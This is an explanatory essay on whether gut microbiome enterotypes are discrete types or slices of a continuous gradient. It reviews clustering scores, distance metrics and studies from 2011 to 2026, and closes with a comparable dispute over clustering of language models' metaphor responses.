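Communities from different clusters share 90% of their composition, so the planted difference adds at most 0.1 to the distance between them. Sampling noise adds to every distance, because each community is a random draw of 3,000 sequences. For $N$ sequences and species with true proportions $p_i$, two draws from the same source will on average be about $\sum_i\sqrt{p_i/(\pi N)}$ apart. If all 500 species were equally common, that would be 0.23. A typical point would then be 0.23 from others in its own cluster and at most 0.33 from those in the next, giving a silhouette of no more than 0.3. Lognormal abundances are uneven, which lowers the noise, but it would have to fall to 0.1 for the silhouette to reach the threshold of 0.5. Prediction strength depends on which centre is nearest, not on how far away it is, so a small, consistent difference is enough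 to identify the right cluster.

The four planted clusters were real but had a low silhouette, the reverse of the evenly spread line, which has a high silhouette but no types. A low silhouette is therefore poor evidence that data form a gradient. Koren and colleagues pointed out that the published silhouettes for the 2011 enterotypes were all 0.25 or less, which they read as weak or no support. The planted clusters' low silhouette is only a limited defence of the enterotypes, because the planted clusters differed in only a tenth of their sequences. Enterotypes are supposed to differ in the most abundant genera of the gut, where a real division should be much easier to detect.

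The planted clusters show that prediction strength can find real divisions, but the study had no control without clusters, such as a synthetic gradient. Prediction strength reports false divisions on the evenly spread line, and the study did not test how often it would do so in data shaped like the gut's.

### Distance metric, score and taxonomic level

In the HMP's 16S stool data, prediction strength gave moderate support for two clusters with weighted UniFrac, and little or no support with the other four distance metrics. Data from other studies gave similar results, both alone and combined with the HMP data. Even with weighted UniFrac, the silhouette index gave only weak support.

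UniFrac differs from the other metrics because it takes evolutionary relationships into account. It places all the bacteria on a family tree and compares how two communities are spread over the branches. In the weighted version, each branch contributes its length multiplied by the difference in the share of each community that descends from it:

$$D_{U}(a,b)=\sum_t \ell_t\,|A_t-B_t| ,$$

where $\ell_t$ is the length of branch $t$ and $A_t$ and $B_t$ are the two shares. The unweighted version considers only whether each branch is present.

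Suppose three communities have 40% of their bacteria in common, and the remaining 60% is *Bacteroides* in the first, *Prevotella* in the second and *Ruminococcus* in the third. The Bray-Curtis distance between every pair is 0.6. Weighted UniFrac places the first two closer to each other than to the third, because *Bacteroides* and *Prevotella* belong to the same order of bacteria and *Ruminococcus* does not. This probably explains why Koren and colleagues found that *Prevotella* strongly influenced the main axis of variation in the 16S stool samples under Jensen-Shannon divergence, but not under weighted UniFrac.

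Koren and colleagues left open whether an enterotype must appear under several metrics to count as robust, or whether weighted UniFrac might be the best metric. One reason to require several is that changing from one abundance-based metric to another stretches some regions of the data and shrinks others, but cannot put people into an empty region. A wide gap should therefore remain visible under any reasonable metric, while a shallow dip in density may disappear. Koren and colleagues acknowledged that unweighted UniFrac is a less fair test because it discards the abundances that define enterotypes.

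The choice of score had just as large an effect. In HMP samples from the middle of the vagina, analysed by genus, prediction strength strongly supported two clusters with three metrics, while the Calinski-Harabasz index was highest for two or three clusters and for nine or ten. When the same samples were analysed by species, the index was highest at ten clusters, much as it would be for points along a line with no types.

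Taxonomic level can change the number of clusters without making them less real. Koren and colleagues also re-analysed vaginal samples from Ravel and colleagues, who had reported species-based types. At the genus level, prediction strength strongly supported two clusters with four of the five distance metrics. At the species level, it moderately supported five clusters with Bray-Curtis and Jensen-Shannon divergence, and strongly supported two with weighted UniFrac. These results are compatible, because weighted UniFrac is tree-based and should merge closely related species. But the five-way division had little or no support in the HMP samples, so only the coarser division held up in both datasets.

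### Gene region, sequencing type and depth

For some stool samples, the HMP had sequenced two stretches of the 16S gene, called V1–V3 and V3–V5, and the evidence for clusters in these samples depended on the stretch and the index used. Prediction strength gave moderate support for two enterotypes in the V3–V5 data and none in the V1–V3 data. The silhouette index instead gave moderate support for two clusters in V1–V3 and only weak support in V3–V5. The Calinski-Harabasz index was highest for three clusters in one region and two in the other.

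The primers used to copy different regions of the 16S gene miss different bacteria. Those for V1–V3, for example, poorly copy the gene of *Bifidobacterium*, which can dominate the guts of infants. Missing a genus could shift the measured distances between people's samples, but it would not explain why two scores differ on which region contains the clusters.

Sequencing all the DNA instead of just the 16S gene usually made little difference. For stool, however, the all-DNA data gave moderate support for two clusters in the HMP samples and strong support in the MetaHIT samples. The clusters split roughly by whether *Prevotella* was present. *Prevotella* made up more than a tenth of the community in 24.2% of the MetaHIT samples and 13.9% of the HMP samples, a difference Koren and colleagues could not explain. The strength of the clustering may therefore depend as much on who was sampled as on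 the sequencing method.

The two ways of grouping sequences, matching them to a reference database and comparing them with one another, agreed at most body sites. At three others (the firm part of the gums, the upper surface of the tongue and the posterior fornix, the deepest part of the vagina), the database method produced moderate support for clusters and the other method produced none. The database method discards every sequence without a match, which increases the apparent share of the dominant genera. Koren and colleagues warned that this may cause overconfidence in enterotypes.

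Doubling the number of sequences per sample from 1,000 to 2,000 had no strong effect. Sampling theory would predict this, because 1,000 sequences already measure a genus at 10% of the community to within about one percentage point. The comparison covers only a twofold change, so it doesn't rule out problems at much lower depths.

Koren and colleagues recommended using two or three distance metrics and at least one absolute score, preferably prediction strength. Lim, Rho and colleagues followed much of this advice in *Stability of Gut Enterotypes in Korean Monozygotic Twins* (2014), using 36 stool samples from 20 twins. The Calinski-Harabasz index was highest for two clusters under all three metrics. The silhouette index, which they used as the absolute score, gave weak support under one metric and none under the other two. They kept the two clusters anyway, partly because two of the metrics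 had assigned every sample identically and larger studies had also found two clusters, but a cut through a gradient could be just as reproducible.

The twins' bacterial genes give some reason to suspect a gradient. When Lim and colleagues clustered the samples by metabolic pathways, all 21 samples of the *Prevotella* enterotype stayed together, but seven of the 15 in the *Bacteroides* enterotype joined them. Those seven had less *Bacteroides* than the other eight and more of the genera typical of the *Prevotella* group. They look like intermediate cases, grouped with *Bacteroides* by genera but with *Prevotella* by metabolic pathways.

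### Discrete types in the vagina

Outside the gut, Koren and colleagues examined 16S data from nine sites in the mouth, three on the skin and three in the vagina. Only the middle of the vagina, the posterior fornix and the firm part of the gums showed moderate to strong clustering. The skin sites showed none, and most of the mouth sites had smooth gradients. At the posterior fornix and the gums, the result depended on how the researchers grouped the sequences, so the middle of the vagina is the most secure case.

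In the posterior fornix, the division follows *Lactobacillus*, a genus that either dominates the community or is nearly absent. Two clusters based on this difference had a silhouette of 0.89 in the all-DNA data, the same as the line whose middle half is empty. At the species level, five clusters, one for each of four *Lactobacillus* species and one for communities without the genus, scored 0.79. The published gut enterotypes scored much lower, at 0.25 or less.

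Even here, eight clusters scored as well as five in the species-level data. Prediction strength did not consistently support any clusters in the all-DNA samples from the posterior fornix, perhaps because the smaller groups had too few members. Prediction strength is set by the worst cluster, so a rare type can lower it even when a wide gap separates that type from the others. Koren and colleagues therefore suggested relying on the silhouette index in such cases, with a strict threshold of 0.75.

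The vaginal results show that the methods can detect discrete types in real bacterial communities. If every body site had produced gradients, noisy sequencing or weak scores might have been the cause. But the same procedures found a strong division in the vagina and at best an unstable one in stool, which makes it more likely that the gut really is different.

### *Bacteroides* gradients and the *Prevotella* group

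Koren and colleagues also looked for gaps directly by placing the stool samples on a two-dimensional map based on weighted UniFrac and estimating how densely the samples were packed at each point. The HMP samples formed one peak, samples from other studies formed two, and the combined data had a main peak and a second, low one. Most people fell between low and high *Bacteroides*, and its level changed smoothly across the map. A two-dimensional map can hide a gap, since samples far apart in other dimensions may land next to each other. But *Bacteroides* is a single measured quantity, and it also varied smoothly.

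*Prevotella* looked more like the marker of a type. In the V3–V5 data, 64.8% of adults had no detectable *Prevotella* among 1,000 sequences, and 90.1% had less than 10%. But 13 samples in the combined dataset had at least 60%, and Koren and colleagues called this tiny group the most enterotype-like cluster they saw in stool. Seven of the 13 samples came from infants or children. Seven of the 13 also came from people outside the West, a group largely missing from the data, so Koren and colleagues expected the cluster to grow as researchers sampled more varied populations.

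A distribution with many zeros and a few high values could come from two types or from one continuous distribution with a long tail. The two differ in how many people have intermediate levels, which 13 samples at one end cannot establish.

### Gaps that larger samples fill

A small sample can make a gradient look like separate groups because it may include nobody from the middle. If 33 people, the number clustered in 2011, are sampled at random from a population spread evenly along a gradient, the widest empty stretch will average about 12% of the gradient's length. With 747 people, it will average about 1%. The problem is worse when the middle is thinly populated. If 5% of the population lies between two dense regions, a random sample of 33 will include none of them about 18% of the time, while a sample of 210 will almost always include some.

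Several groups made this argument about enterotypes. In *Categorization of the gut microbiota*, Jeffery, Claesson and colleagues (2012) wrote that sorting people by dominant genera "may have oversimplified a complex situation", and favoured gradients instead. Koren and colleagues expected the boundaries seen in small populations to blur as studies added intermediate samples. This was a reasonable conjecture at the time, and they listed study size among the factors that still needed testing.

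Gorvitovskaia and colleagues put it to the test. In earlier work on more than 200 HMP participants, members of the team had found that samples rich in *Prevotella* did form a separate cluster, and had predicted that the separation would shrink with more data. For *Interpreting Prevotella and Bacteroides as biomarkers of diet and lifestyle*, they pooled 747 samples from five studies and computed what they called the *Prevotella* ratio,

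$$r=\frac{\text{Prevotella}}{\text{Bacteroides}+\text{Prevotella}} ,$$

which runs from 0 for a person with only *Bacteroides* to 1 for a person with only *Prevotella*. The pooled samples covered the full range. Americans and Europeans had relatively few intermediate values, and studies with more rural participants had more. *Prevotella* made up between 10% and 40% of the community in 16% of samples, which is a sizeable middle for a supposed division. An earlier team had found a natural break in the logarithm of the ratio of the two genera, but Gorvitovskaia and colleagues could find no such break in the combined data.

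The choice of people sampled therefore matters as well as their number. A study that compares city dwellers in the West with villagers elsewhere may find a gap between the two groups because it recruited nobody with an intermediate way of life. Adding more people from the same two places might not fill the gap.

Pooling studies can hide a real gap or create a false one, because laboratories differ in how they extract and sequence DNA. Gorvitovskaia and colleagues found that 291 samples from one study of people in Malawi, Venezuela and the United States were separated from all the others, so they left them out of the main map and analysed them separately. In this set too, there were fewer intermediate samples than in the combined studies, although distinct clusters were not clear. Samples fill the range of the *Prevotella* ratio, which is good evidence against an empty middle, but there could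 still be two dense regions with a sparser one between them.

In their second test, the team removed *Bacteroides* and *Prevotella* from the data. They had already labelled each sample by its most abundant genus and drawn an ellipse around each group. The three ellipses touched without overlapping when both genera were included, but two lay almost entirely inside the third after the genera were removed. The team also found no other bacteria that consistently accompanied either genus across studies.

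Removing the variables that define a classification is bound to weaken it, just as blood groups would be harder to recover without antigen data. The result counts more against the idea that an enterotype is a whole community, in which the dominant genus occurs with a characteristic set of other microbes. If those other microbes vary from study to study, the label conveys little beyond the level of one or two genera. Gorvitovskaia and colleagues proposed calling *Bacteroides* and *Prevotella* biomarkers of diet and lifestyle instead, which keeps the useful correlations without implying separate types.

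### Changes within one person

The comparison with blood groups also suggested that a person keeps the same enterotype for life. Dan Knights, the second author of the 2013 study, tested this with colleagues in 2014. According to Cheng and Ning, they projected a year of daily stool samples from one person onto the 2011 clusters. The person's gut moved from one enterotype to another over several days. Gorvitovskaia and colleagues report that up to 30% of samples in one dataset shifted between enterotypes.

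If a person's gut can switch enterotype, then enterotype is not a fixed trait like blood group, but the types could still be discrete. A gut could have two stable states and cross quickly between them. In *Ecology of bacteria in the human gastrointestinal tract*, Trosvik and de Muinck (2015) found this kind of pattern in one participant, whose samples over time formed two distinct clusters. To distinguish a jump between states from a gradual drift across an arbitrary line, researchers need to know how much time a gut spends in between.

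Two feeding trials that Cheng and Ning describe look more like drift. In a ten-day trial with ten participants, one person moved from the *Bacteroides* enterotype to the *Prevotella* enterotype and back the next day. In a six-week trial of capsaicin, the compound that makes chillies hot, two of 12 participants changed from the *Prevotella* enterotype to the *Bacteroides* one, but both still had far more *Prevotella* than the other members of their new group.

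Most people keep their enterotype for some time. In the Korean study, 13 of 16 twins had the same one after about two years, compared with about eight expected by chance. *Temporal variability in quantitative human gut microbiome profiles*, a study of 20 people, also found that consecutive samples stayed within an enterotype more often than a random process would predict. Neither result shows whether enterotypes are real types or slices of a continuous gradient. A person's gut is similar from one day to the next, so anyone who is not close to a boundary will usually stay on the same side of it.

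The 20-person study also found that samples can differ widely in their bacteria even when they share a stable enterotype label. It used four enterotypes, two of them associated with *Bacteroides*. One of these two, Bact2, was as stable as the others, but two Bact2 samples typically differed more in composition than a sample of the other *Bacteroides* type and one of the *Prevotella* type did.

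## Larger gut datasets and their conflicting verdicts

The 2011 team had 33 stool samples. Microbiologists now have thousands, but the extra data have not settled the argument. In 2018, proponents and critics agreed to keep the concept of enterotypes, defined as dense regions of a continuous landscape. In 2023, a team re-analysed about 14,000 American samples and found no enterotypes. In 2024, another team reported that it had confirmed them in 16,772 samples from 38 countries. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams used different standards for what counts as an enterotype.

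### Dense regions of a continuous landscape

*Enterotypes in the landscape of gut microbial community composition* (Costea, Hildebrand and colleagues, 2018) attempted to reconcile the two sides. Arumugam, Raes and Bork from the 2011 study co-wrote it with several of that study's critics, including Ley and Knights from the 2013 re-analysis. Knights had also led *Rethinking "enterotypes"* (2014), which concluded that the distribution seems to be continuous. The joint paper defended enterotypes as a useful description that might become relevant in clinical practice. According to Bulygin and colleagues, it proposed a more careful definition, in which some regions are denser than others but the structure is not discrete.

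*Stratification and Variation of the Human Gut Microbiota*, a doctoral thesis (Costea, 2016), had already suggested that the dense regions might be "weak attractors", an attractor being a state towards which a system tends to move. Costea assumed three enterotypes, with the same driver genera as in 2011, and trained a classifier on a reference dataset to find the attractor closest to each new sample. This solves the practical problem of a person's label depending on who else is in the study. But because the classifier assumes the number of types, its labels are not evidence for that number.

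Calling a dense region an attractor is also a claim about change over time, and in a collection of single samples, a dense region may only mean that many people eat alike. Density also depends on who is recruited. If a study doubles its share of Europeans, the region where European guts lie becomes twice as dense, and a peak may appear or vanish, whereas a true gap stays empty whatever the mix of people. The claim that dense regions exist is therefore weaker than the claim that separate types exist, and pooled data cannot easily establish or refute it.

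### A search for stable, separate clusters

Bulygin and colleagues set a higher standard, requiring groups to be balanced in size, stable and distinct. They used 9,511 samples from the American Gut Project and 4,587 from the HMP, the main source for the 2013 re-analysis, and analysed each dataset at the order, family and genus levels. They kept the datasets separate because each project's samples formed their own cloud, probably due to differences in laboratory procedure.

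After the team removed rare taxa, each sample was a point with about 100 coordinates at the genus level. Principal component analysis reduced these to 47 for the American Gut data and 40 for the HMP data while keeping 99% of the variance. The team then used distances between close neighbours to estimate each cloud's intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to specify a position within it. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours if the data lie along a curve and quadruples it if they lie on a surface. At the genus level, the estimate was eight dimensions for the American Gut data and six for the HMP data.

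The team then mapped the data into that many dimensions with six algorithms designed to preserve distances or neighbourhoods, including t-SNE and UMAP, which researchers often use to draw two-dimensional maps of complex data. Finally, they clustered every version of the data, including the original proportions under four distance metrics, using many settings of PAM, HDBSCAN and spectral clustering. Spectral clustering links neighbouring points into a network and cuts it where few links cross.

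They graded the partitions with four scores. Two were the silhouette index and prediction strength. Another was the Davies-Bouldin index, which adds the average distances of two clusters' points from their own centres and divides by the distance between the centres, so lower is better. The fourth, density-based clustering validation (DBCV), looks for sparse regions between clusters of any shape. Roughly, let $r$ be the longest link needed to chain a cluster's points together and $g$ the shortest link to another cluster, with both lengthened where points are sparse. The cluster's score is

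$$\frac{g-r}{\max(g,r)},$$

and DBCV averages these scores, weighted by cluster size. On the evenly spread line, links across the cut are no longer than links elsewhere, so the score is about zero or below. With the middle half of the line empty and 100 points, it is about 0.9. Bulygin and colleagues accepted any positive value.

Fifteen partitions passed either the silhouette and Davies-Bouldin thresholds or the DBCV and prediction strength thresholds. None passed all four.

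| | Threshold | Six partitions that passed on silhouette and Davies-Bouldin | Nine partitions that passed on DBCV and prediction strength | Artificial data with planted clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | at least 0.5 | 0.60 to 0.74 | −0.02 to 0.23 | above 0.8 |
| Davies-Bouldin | at most 0.6 | 0.49 to 0.60 | 0.87 to 1.38 | below 0.3 |
| DBCV | above 0 | −0.92 to −0.63 | 0.10 to 0.25 | above 0.8 |
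| Prediction strength | at least 0.8 | 0.91 to 1.00 | 0.97 to 1.00 | above 0.99 |
| Share of samples in largest cluster | | over 95% | over 95% | balanced |

In all fifteen, one cluster held more than 95% of the samples. Only two of the fifteen were at the genus level, where proponents define enterotypes, and those two had silhouette scores of 0.23 and −0.02.

Prediction strength was high throughout, but the small clusters changed with the mapping and clustering algorithms. A cluster can therefore reappear almost perfectly in each half of a dataset and still disappear under another method. Bulygin and colleagues attributed the small clusters to mapping algorithms that separate groups of points from the edge of a continuous cloud.

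In *Supporting Information of Absence of enterotypes in the human gut microbiomes*, Bulygin, Shatov and colleagues also imposed the three 2011 types on the data, assigning each sample by its levels of *Bacteroides*, *Prevotella* and *Ruminococcus*. The resulting groups were balanced and stable but poorly separated according to DBCV, a pattern that slicing a gradient would also produce.

When Bulygin and colleagues ran a shorter version of the procedure on the three 2011 datasets, no partition passed every test. The partition that came closest, in the 33 original samples, reproduced the published enterotypes. Prediction strength was lower than in the large datasets, and they suspected that small samples had made the original finding possible. The lower score only weakly supports this, because prediction strength rises with sample size even for a false division.

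### Limits of the search

To check that their methods could find clusters, Bulygin and colleagues created nine artificial datasets of 3,000 points, each with two to four clusters and 10% noise. The best partitions recovered the clusters almost perfectly, so the team concluded that enterotypes were absent from the gut data rather than missed by the method. But the artificial clusters were easy to find, with silhouette scores above 0.8. The test is good evidence that the method would detect clusters separated by wide gaps, but much weaker evidence for overlapping peaks in density.

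Requiring clusters to pass all four scores nearly rules out overlapping peaks in advance. In two round Gaussian clusters with six dimensions, the estimated number for the HMP data at the genus level, points lie on average 2.35 standard deviations from their cluster's centre. The Davies-Bouldin index therefore falls to 0.6 only when the centres are $2\times2.35/0.6\approx7.8$ standard deviations apart, although two separate peaks exist once that distance exceeds two standard deviations.

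HDBSCAN and DBCV, which are better suited to such peaks, also yielded no balanced partition, so strong peaks are unlikely, though weak ones remain possible. Density was uneven on two-dimensional maps of the samples, and separate islands remained when Bulygin and colleagues kept only the densest areas. On the UMAP maps, these islands differed mainly in *Bacteroides*, *Prevotella* and an unclassified group. The team attributed the islands to variation in these genera and to the mapping algorithms, and noted that uneven density was consistent with the 2018 paper. The two papers therefore report similar facts and differ mostly over whether uneven density should be called enterotypes.

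The team also discarded any cluster with less than 5% of the samples. In the American Gut data, a type needed at least 476 people, so a real type found in 3% of the population would have been discarded even if it was clearly separated from the others. The small clusters' changing membership is a better reason to doubt them than their size. Before clustering, the team had also removed up to 10% of the samples, choosing those that the maps reproduced worst. Removing points from sparse regions tends to widen gaps, which makes clusters easier to find, but it could also delete members of a rare type.

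They also repeated the analysis without samples in which one taxon exceeded 70% of the community, and again found only partitions with more than 95% of samples in one cluster. This makes it less likely that a few extreme communities distorted the maps. However, at the genus level this exclusion removed 23% of the HMP samples, including those that should best fit a type named after a dominant genus.

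Both datasets came from the United States, where communities rich in *Prevotella* are fairly uncommon. Bulygin and colleagues accepted that sampling people with sharply different diets and lifestyles might reveal a more discrete structure. More varied sampling could also make the structure look more continuous, since earlier studies with more rural participants filled in many of the missing intermediate values between *Bacteroides* and *Prevotella*.

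### Fuzzy membership

In the largest study, which has much broader coverage, Keller, Nishijima and colleagues found robust clusters whichever taxonomy they used to classify the bacteria (*Refined enterotyping reveals dysbiosis in global fecal metagenomes*, a 2024 preprint revised in 2025). They concluded that the study "confirms the enterotypes", but also that the results reflected "some continuity". The agreement across taxonomies rules out the choice of taxonomy as the source of the clusters, but they could still be slices of a continuous gradient.

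Their method, fuzzy k-means, gives each sample a degree of membership in every cluster. In the standard version, if $d_{ij}$ is the distance from sample $i$ to centre $j$, the membership is commonly

$$u_{ij}=\frac{1/d_{ij}^2}{\sum_l 1/d_{il}^2},$$

so that each sample's memberships add up to 1. Suppose the evenly spread line has centres at 0.25 and 0.75. A point at 0.4 belongs 84% to the left cluster and 16% to the right, and a point in the middle belongs equally to both. A quarter of all points have no membership above 90%. If the middle half of the line is empty and the centres are at 0.125 and 0.875, every point has a membership of at least 96%.

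Fuzzy k-means still returns as many clusters as the analyst requests. The distribution of memberships helps distinguish types from slices, because few people should be split between clusters if the types are real. The continuity that Keller and colleagues acknowledge therefore matters more for this question than the robustness of their clusters.

They also found that the strength of classification was related to health, and used it to create an Enterotype Dysbiosis Score (dysbiosis is a disturbed state of the gut community). EMBL, which hosts the team's classification tool, explains that the score inverts a sample's highest strength and rescales it to run from 0 to 1, so a weak fit to every enterotype counts as more dysbiotic. But a sample can fit weakly because it is unlike all the enterotypes or because it lies halfway between two healthy ones. On the evenly spread line, the person in the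 middle would get the highest dysbiosis score.

### Enterosignatures

Frioux, Ansorge and colleagues (2023), in *Enterosignatures define common bacterial guilds in the human gut microbiome*, abandoned the idea that each person has one type. They described each gut as a mixture of guilds, groups of bacteria that tend to occur together. Their method, non-negative matrix factorisation, approximates the table $X$ of samples and genera by a product of two smaller tables with no negative entries:

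$$X\approx WH.$$

Each row of $H$ is an enterosignature, a weighted list of genera, and each row of $W$ gives the amount of each signature in one sample. Moving from enterotypes to enterosignatures resembles moving from k-means to a sparse autoencoder.

Frioux and colleagues analysed 5,230 metagenomes and found that two signatures explained 37.9% of the variance in the genera, while ten explained 79.9%. To choose a number in this range, they held out blocks of samples and genera and tested how well the model predicted them. This favoured five signatures, which explained 64% of the variance and centred on *Bacteroides*, *Prevotella*, *Bifidobacterium*, *Escherichia* and the phylum Firmicutes. Signatures beyond these five looked specific to this dataset.

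Only 12% of adult samples had a single signature, while 47% of samples needed two and 30% needed three. The proportions varied strongly between people, so these combinations were not fixed mixtures that could count as types.

The team also measured how much information a single label loses. Among adults, the five proportions had a correlation of 0.73 with the original genus data. When the team kept only each sample's dominant signature, the correlation fell to 0.41, the same as for three enterotypes found with PAM. Five proportions hold more information than one label, but the drop shows how much a label leaves out even when it is based on the same signatures.

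Three of the five signatures correspond to the original 2011 enterotypes. The *Bacteroides* and *Prevotella* signatures tended to exclude each other, with a correlation of −0.63 in the main dataset but only −0.11 in samples from non-Western countries. Samples taken over time from 1,239 people also give the attractor idea some support, because dominance tended to shift towards the *Bacteroides* signature, especially in infants and after antibiotics. This is evidence of a preferred state, but such a state can exist without a gap separating it from others.

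Enterosignatures may not be natural units either. Factorisation would turn a smooth gradient between two extremes into a mixture of two signatures. *Detecting signatures underlying the composition of biological data* (2025) reports a signature that combines *Escherichia* and *Bifidobacterium*, which Frioux and colleagues had placed in separate signatures. When each sample was labelled by its main signature, 83% of the labels matched the enterotypes of Keller and colleagues, but the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical partitions, was only 0.47. Samples that the 2025 signatures described poorly tended to have high Enterotype Dysbiosis Scores, which suggests that the score detects unusual communities as well as intermediate ones.

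### The number of types in current studies

Researchers still haven't agreed on how many enterotypes there are. EMBL's tool uses three by default, but also offers two from fuzzy clustering and two, three or four from PAM. Many other studies fit a Dirichlet multinomial mixture. In this model, each community comes from one of $k$ types, communities of the same type vary around a typical composition, and the sequences in a sample are random draws from the community. Analysts fit the model for several values of $k$ and choose one using a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters.

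Unlike the Calinski-Harabasz index, this procedure can return a single type. But each component has a simple shape, so the model may need several to fit one long or curved gradient, and a larger sample can justify more components. The best $k$ is the number of components that describes the data efficiently, whether or not gaps separate them.

Recent results vary in the number of types and the bacteria that define them. *Gut enterotype- and body mass index (BMI)-dependent effects of anthocyanin supplementation* (2025) reports two enterotypes that accounted for about 4.4% of the variation between participants. *Bacterial and fungal biomarkers in irritable bowel syndrome (IBS)* (2026) also reports two, but *Bacteroides* dominates both, so there is no *Prevotella* type. *Impact of Ginger on Gut Microbiota Composition and Function* (2025) reports two enterotypes from just 24 samples, with the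 number of types chosen by the Calinski-Harabasz index.

*Oropharyngeal resistome remains stable during COVID-19 therapy* (2024) describes three enterotypes. The researchers repeated the clustering with ten random seeds, got three groups in seven runs, and took this as confirmation. But changing only the seed gave a different number of groups in the other three runs, so this is weak evidence that the enterotypes are real types.

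Other studies use four enterotypes. *Taxonomic diversity of fecal microbiota associated with different metabolic phenotypes* (2026), on residents of Arkhangelsk in Russia, reports *Bacteroides* at about 16% in two of them and about 5% in the other two. *Linking visceral fat accumulation to gut microbiota* (2026) also uses four groups, while *Bacteroides- and Prevotella-enriched gut microbial clusters associate with metabolic risks*, on a large Japanese cohort, starts with four and refines them into seven. A 2026 review, *The selection of matching donors for patients in fecal microbiota transplantation*, treats only the *Bacteroides* and *Prevotella* types as reproducible.

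Some of the concept's founders now use types that they say are not discrete. Daryoush, Proost and colleagues (2026) sorted 4,500 samples into four "non-discrete" enterotypes in *Microbiome variation across the intestinal dysbiosis landscape is linked to inflammation*, a study from Raes's group. They then divided the 776 samples of one enterotype, *Bacteroides* 2 (Bact2), into three areas. The mixture model assigned 754 of these samples (97%) to an area with at least 90% probability, but the team described the areas as regions of a continuous landscape.

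The two statements are compatible. In data with many genera, small differences in each can add up to near certainty about which of two components fits a sample better, even if the sample lies between them. High assignment probabilities are therefore poor evidence of a gap. The areas also depended on which cohorts were included. When the team left out the general-population cohort, which supplied 2,997 of the 4,500 samples, an area linked to slow digestion no longer separated clearly from one with no obvious link to health. An area linked to inflammation was less affected.

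### Prediction with categories and continuous measures

Costea and colleagues could accept all of this and still defend enterotypes, because their case rests on usefulness, for which there is evidence. Daryoush and colleagues found Bact2 in 67% of samples from patients with inflammatory bowel disease, compared with 11% in the general population. In the Japanese cohort, a similar enterotype was associated with 1.51 times the odds of obesity and 1.49 times the odds of high blood pressure. The 2026 review *Gut dysbiosis in oncology* lists proposed uses in colorectal cancer and type 2 diabetes, and in predicting who will respond to probiotics.

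However, a category can predict disease well without being a real type. If people are spread evenly along a line and disease risk rises steadily along it, dividing the line into two equal slices keeps three quarters of the variation in risk that a person's exact position would explain. The slices then predict disease less well than the underlying measurement, but they could predict it better if risk jumped near a boundary or if the measurement were noisy.

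A continuous measure also has to capture the right kind of variation. In *Gut microbiome mediates the association between dietary quality and metabolic risk*, Bartsch, Hemmelrath and colleagues (2026) compared several descriptions of the same 269 adults. They scored metabolic risk from waist size, blood pressure, blood fats and glucose. When they divided the adults into three enterotypes, the *Bacteroides* group had a higher risk than the other two. They found no significant difference with two enterotypes, and the continuous ratio of *Prevotella* to *Bacteroides* did no better.

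The ratio probably failed because it ignores the Firmicutes, which defined the largest of the three groups (152 people). Risk did vary with other continuous measures, rising with the Enterotype Dysbiosis Score and falling as certain individual genera became more common. One genus-level group, Ruminococcaceae NK4A214, statistically accounted for 10% to 15% of the association between diet and metabolic risk. These results favour measuring the relevant bacteria over choosing between two and three types, though a study of people at a single point in time cannot establish that the bacteria cause the difference in risk.

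Frioux and colleagues found that enterosignatures explained more of the variation in people's health and other characteristics than enterotypes did, but enterotypes were more closely related to the number of bacterial genes and the density of bacteria in stool. Labels from PAM also explained more of that variation than the full genus data did, perhaps because reducing the data removed noise. A fair test would therefore compare enterotypes with a few well-chosen continuous scores, as well as with hundreds of raw proportions.

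According to the 2026 review of donor matching, stool transplant outcomes correlate with whether donor and recipient share an enterotype, and also with how similar their whole gut communities are. Comparing whole communities avoids false mismatches between similar people on either side of an enterotype boundary. *Gut Microbiome Wellness Index 2 enhances health status prediction* (2024) describes a health score, built on 8,069 metagenomes, that uses bacterial profiles and does not require an enterotype.

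Doctors need categories because they must either give a treatment or withhold it. The best threshold for that choice depends on the patient's risk and on the treatment's benefits and harms, so it differs from one decision to the next. But a clustering algorithm places its boundary using bacterial composition alone.

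## Clusters found directly in hidden states and embeddings

Language model researchers have had a dispute much like the one over the number of gut types. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers form "just two primary clusters". In September 2026, critics applied several clustering methods to new responses and to some of the original ones. In the original responses, they found between 0 and 44 clusters, depending on the method, the settings and the sample.

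Both teams in this dispute passed the models' finished responses to an embedding model, a separate network that turns a whole text into one vector and places texts with similar meanings close together. Clusters of these vectors therefore describe the texts as the embedding model represents them, not the activations of the models that wrote the metaphors.

### Two clusters in a plot of metaphors

Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 responses from each model and used principal component analysis (PCA) to plot the 1,250 vectors in two dimensions. The responses formed a large group that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver. They presented this as one example of models' wider tendency to give similar answers to open-ended questions, but cautioned that dividing the responses into river and weaver may oversimplify.

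PCA does not use cluster labels, so it avoids the main fault of the 2011 enterotype plot, but a two-axis plot can still leave out much of the variance. The critics collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 mostly newer models, along with metaphors about 11 other topics. Across the topics, the first two components captured 25% to 41% of the variance. Jiang and colleagues also shared 2,150 of their own responses, from 43 open-weight models, a different set from the 25 used for the plot. In these responses, the first two components captured only 18% or 19% of the variance, depending on the embedding model, and reaching 90% took more than 150 components.

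These figures rule out two tight clusters, because the distance between them would account for nearly all the variance, but the data could still form two separate clusters. Suppose two equal, round Gaussian clusters in 1,000 dimensions have centres ten standard deviations apart. Fewer than one point in a million would lie closer to the other cluster's centre than to its own. The variance along the line joining the centres is 26, with 1 from the spread within each cluster and 25 from the distance between them. Each of the other 999 directions has a variance of 1, so the direction that separates the clusters holds only about 2.5% of the total variance.

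### Cluster counts under three methods

The critics then clustered the vectors in 128 dimensions instead of two, using three methods. The first was a mixture model, which describes the points as a sum of round patches on a sphere. The second was HDBSCAN, the density-based method, with a minimum cluster size of 15. The third was spectral clustering, applied to a network that linked each response to its 20 nearest neighbours. The Laplacian matrix of a network with $k$ disconnected pieces has exactly $k$ zero eigenvalues, so this method estimates the number of clusters by counting the eigenvalues near zero, up to the first large jump.

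| Method | New responses (750) | Original responses (2,150) | Samples of the original responses (750 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model | 31 | 42 | 16 to 18 |
| HDBSCAN | 11 | 5 | 2 to 3 |
| Spectral clustering | 14 | 4 | 1 to 3 |

The table supports only the conclusion that the vectors have no stable number of clusters, which is weaker than the critics' conclusion that there are many more than two. The mixture model's count fell by more than half when the critics drew smaller samples of the original responses, each from 15 of the 43 models. Some of that drop may come from leaving out models with unusual answers. But mixture models also tend to add components as a sample grows, as they do with gut communities, so 42 is no more likely than two to be the number of types.

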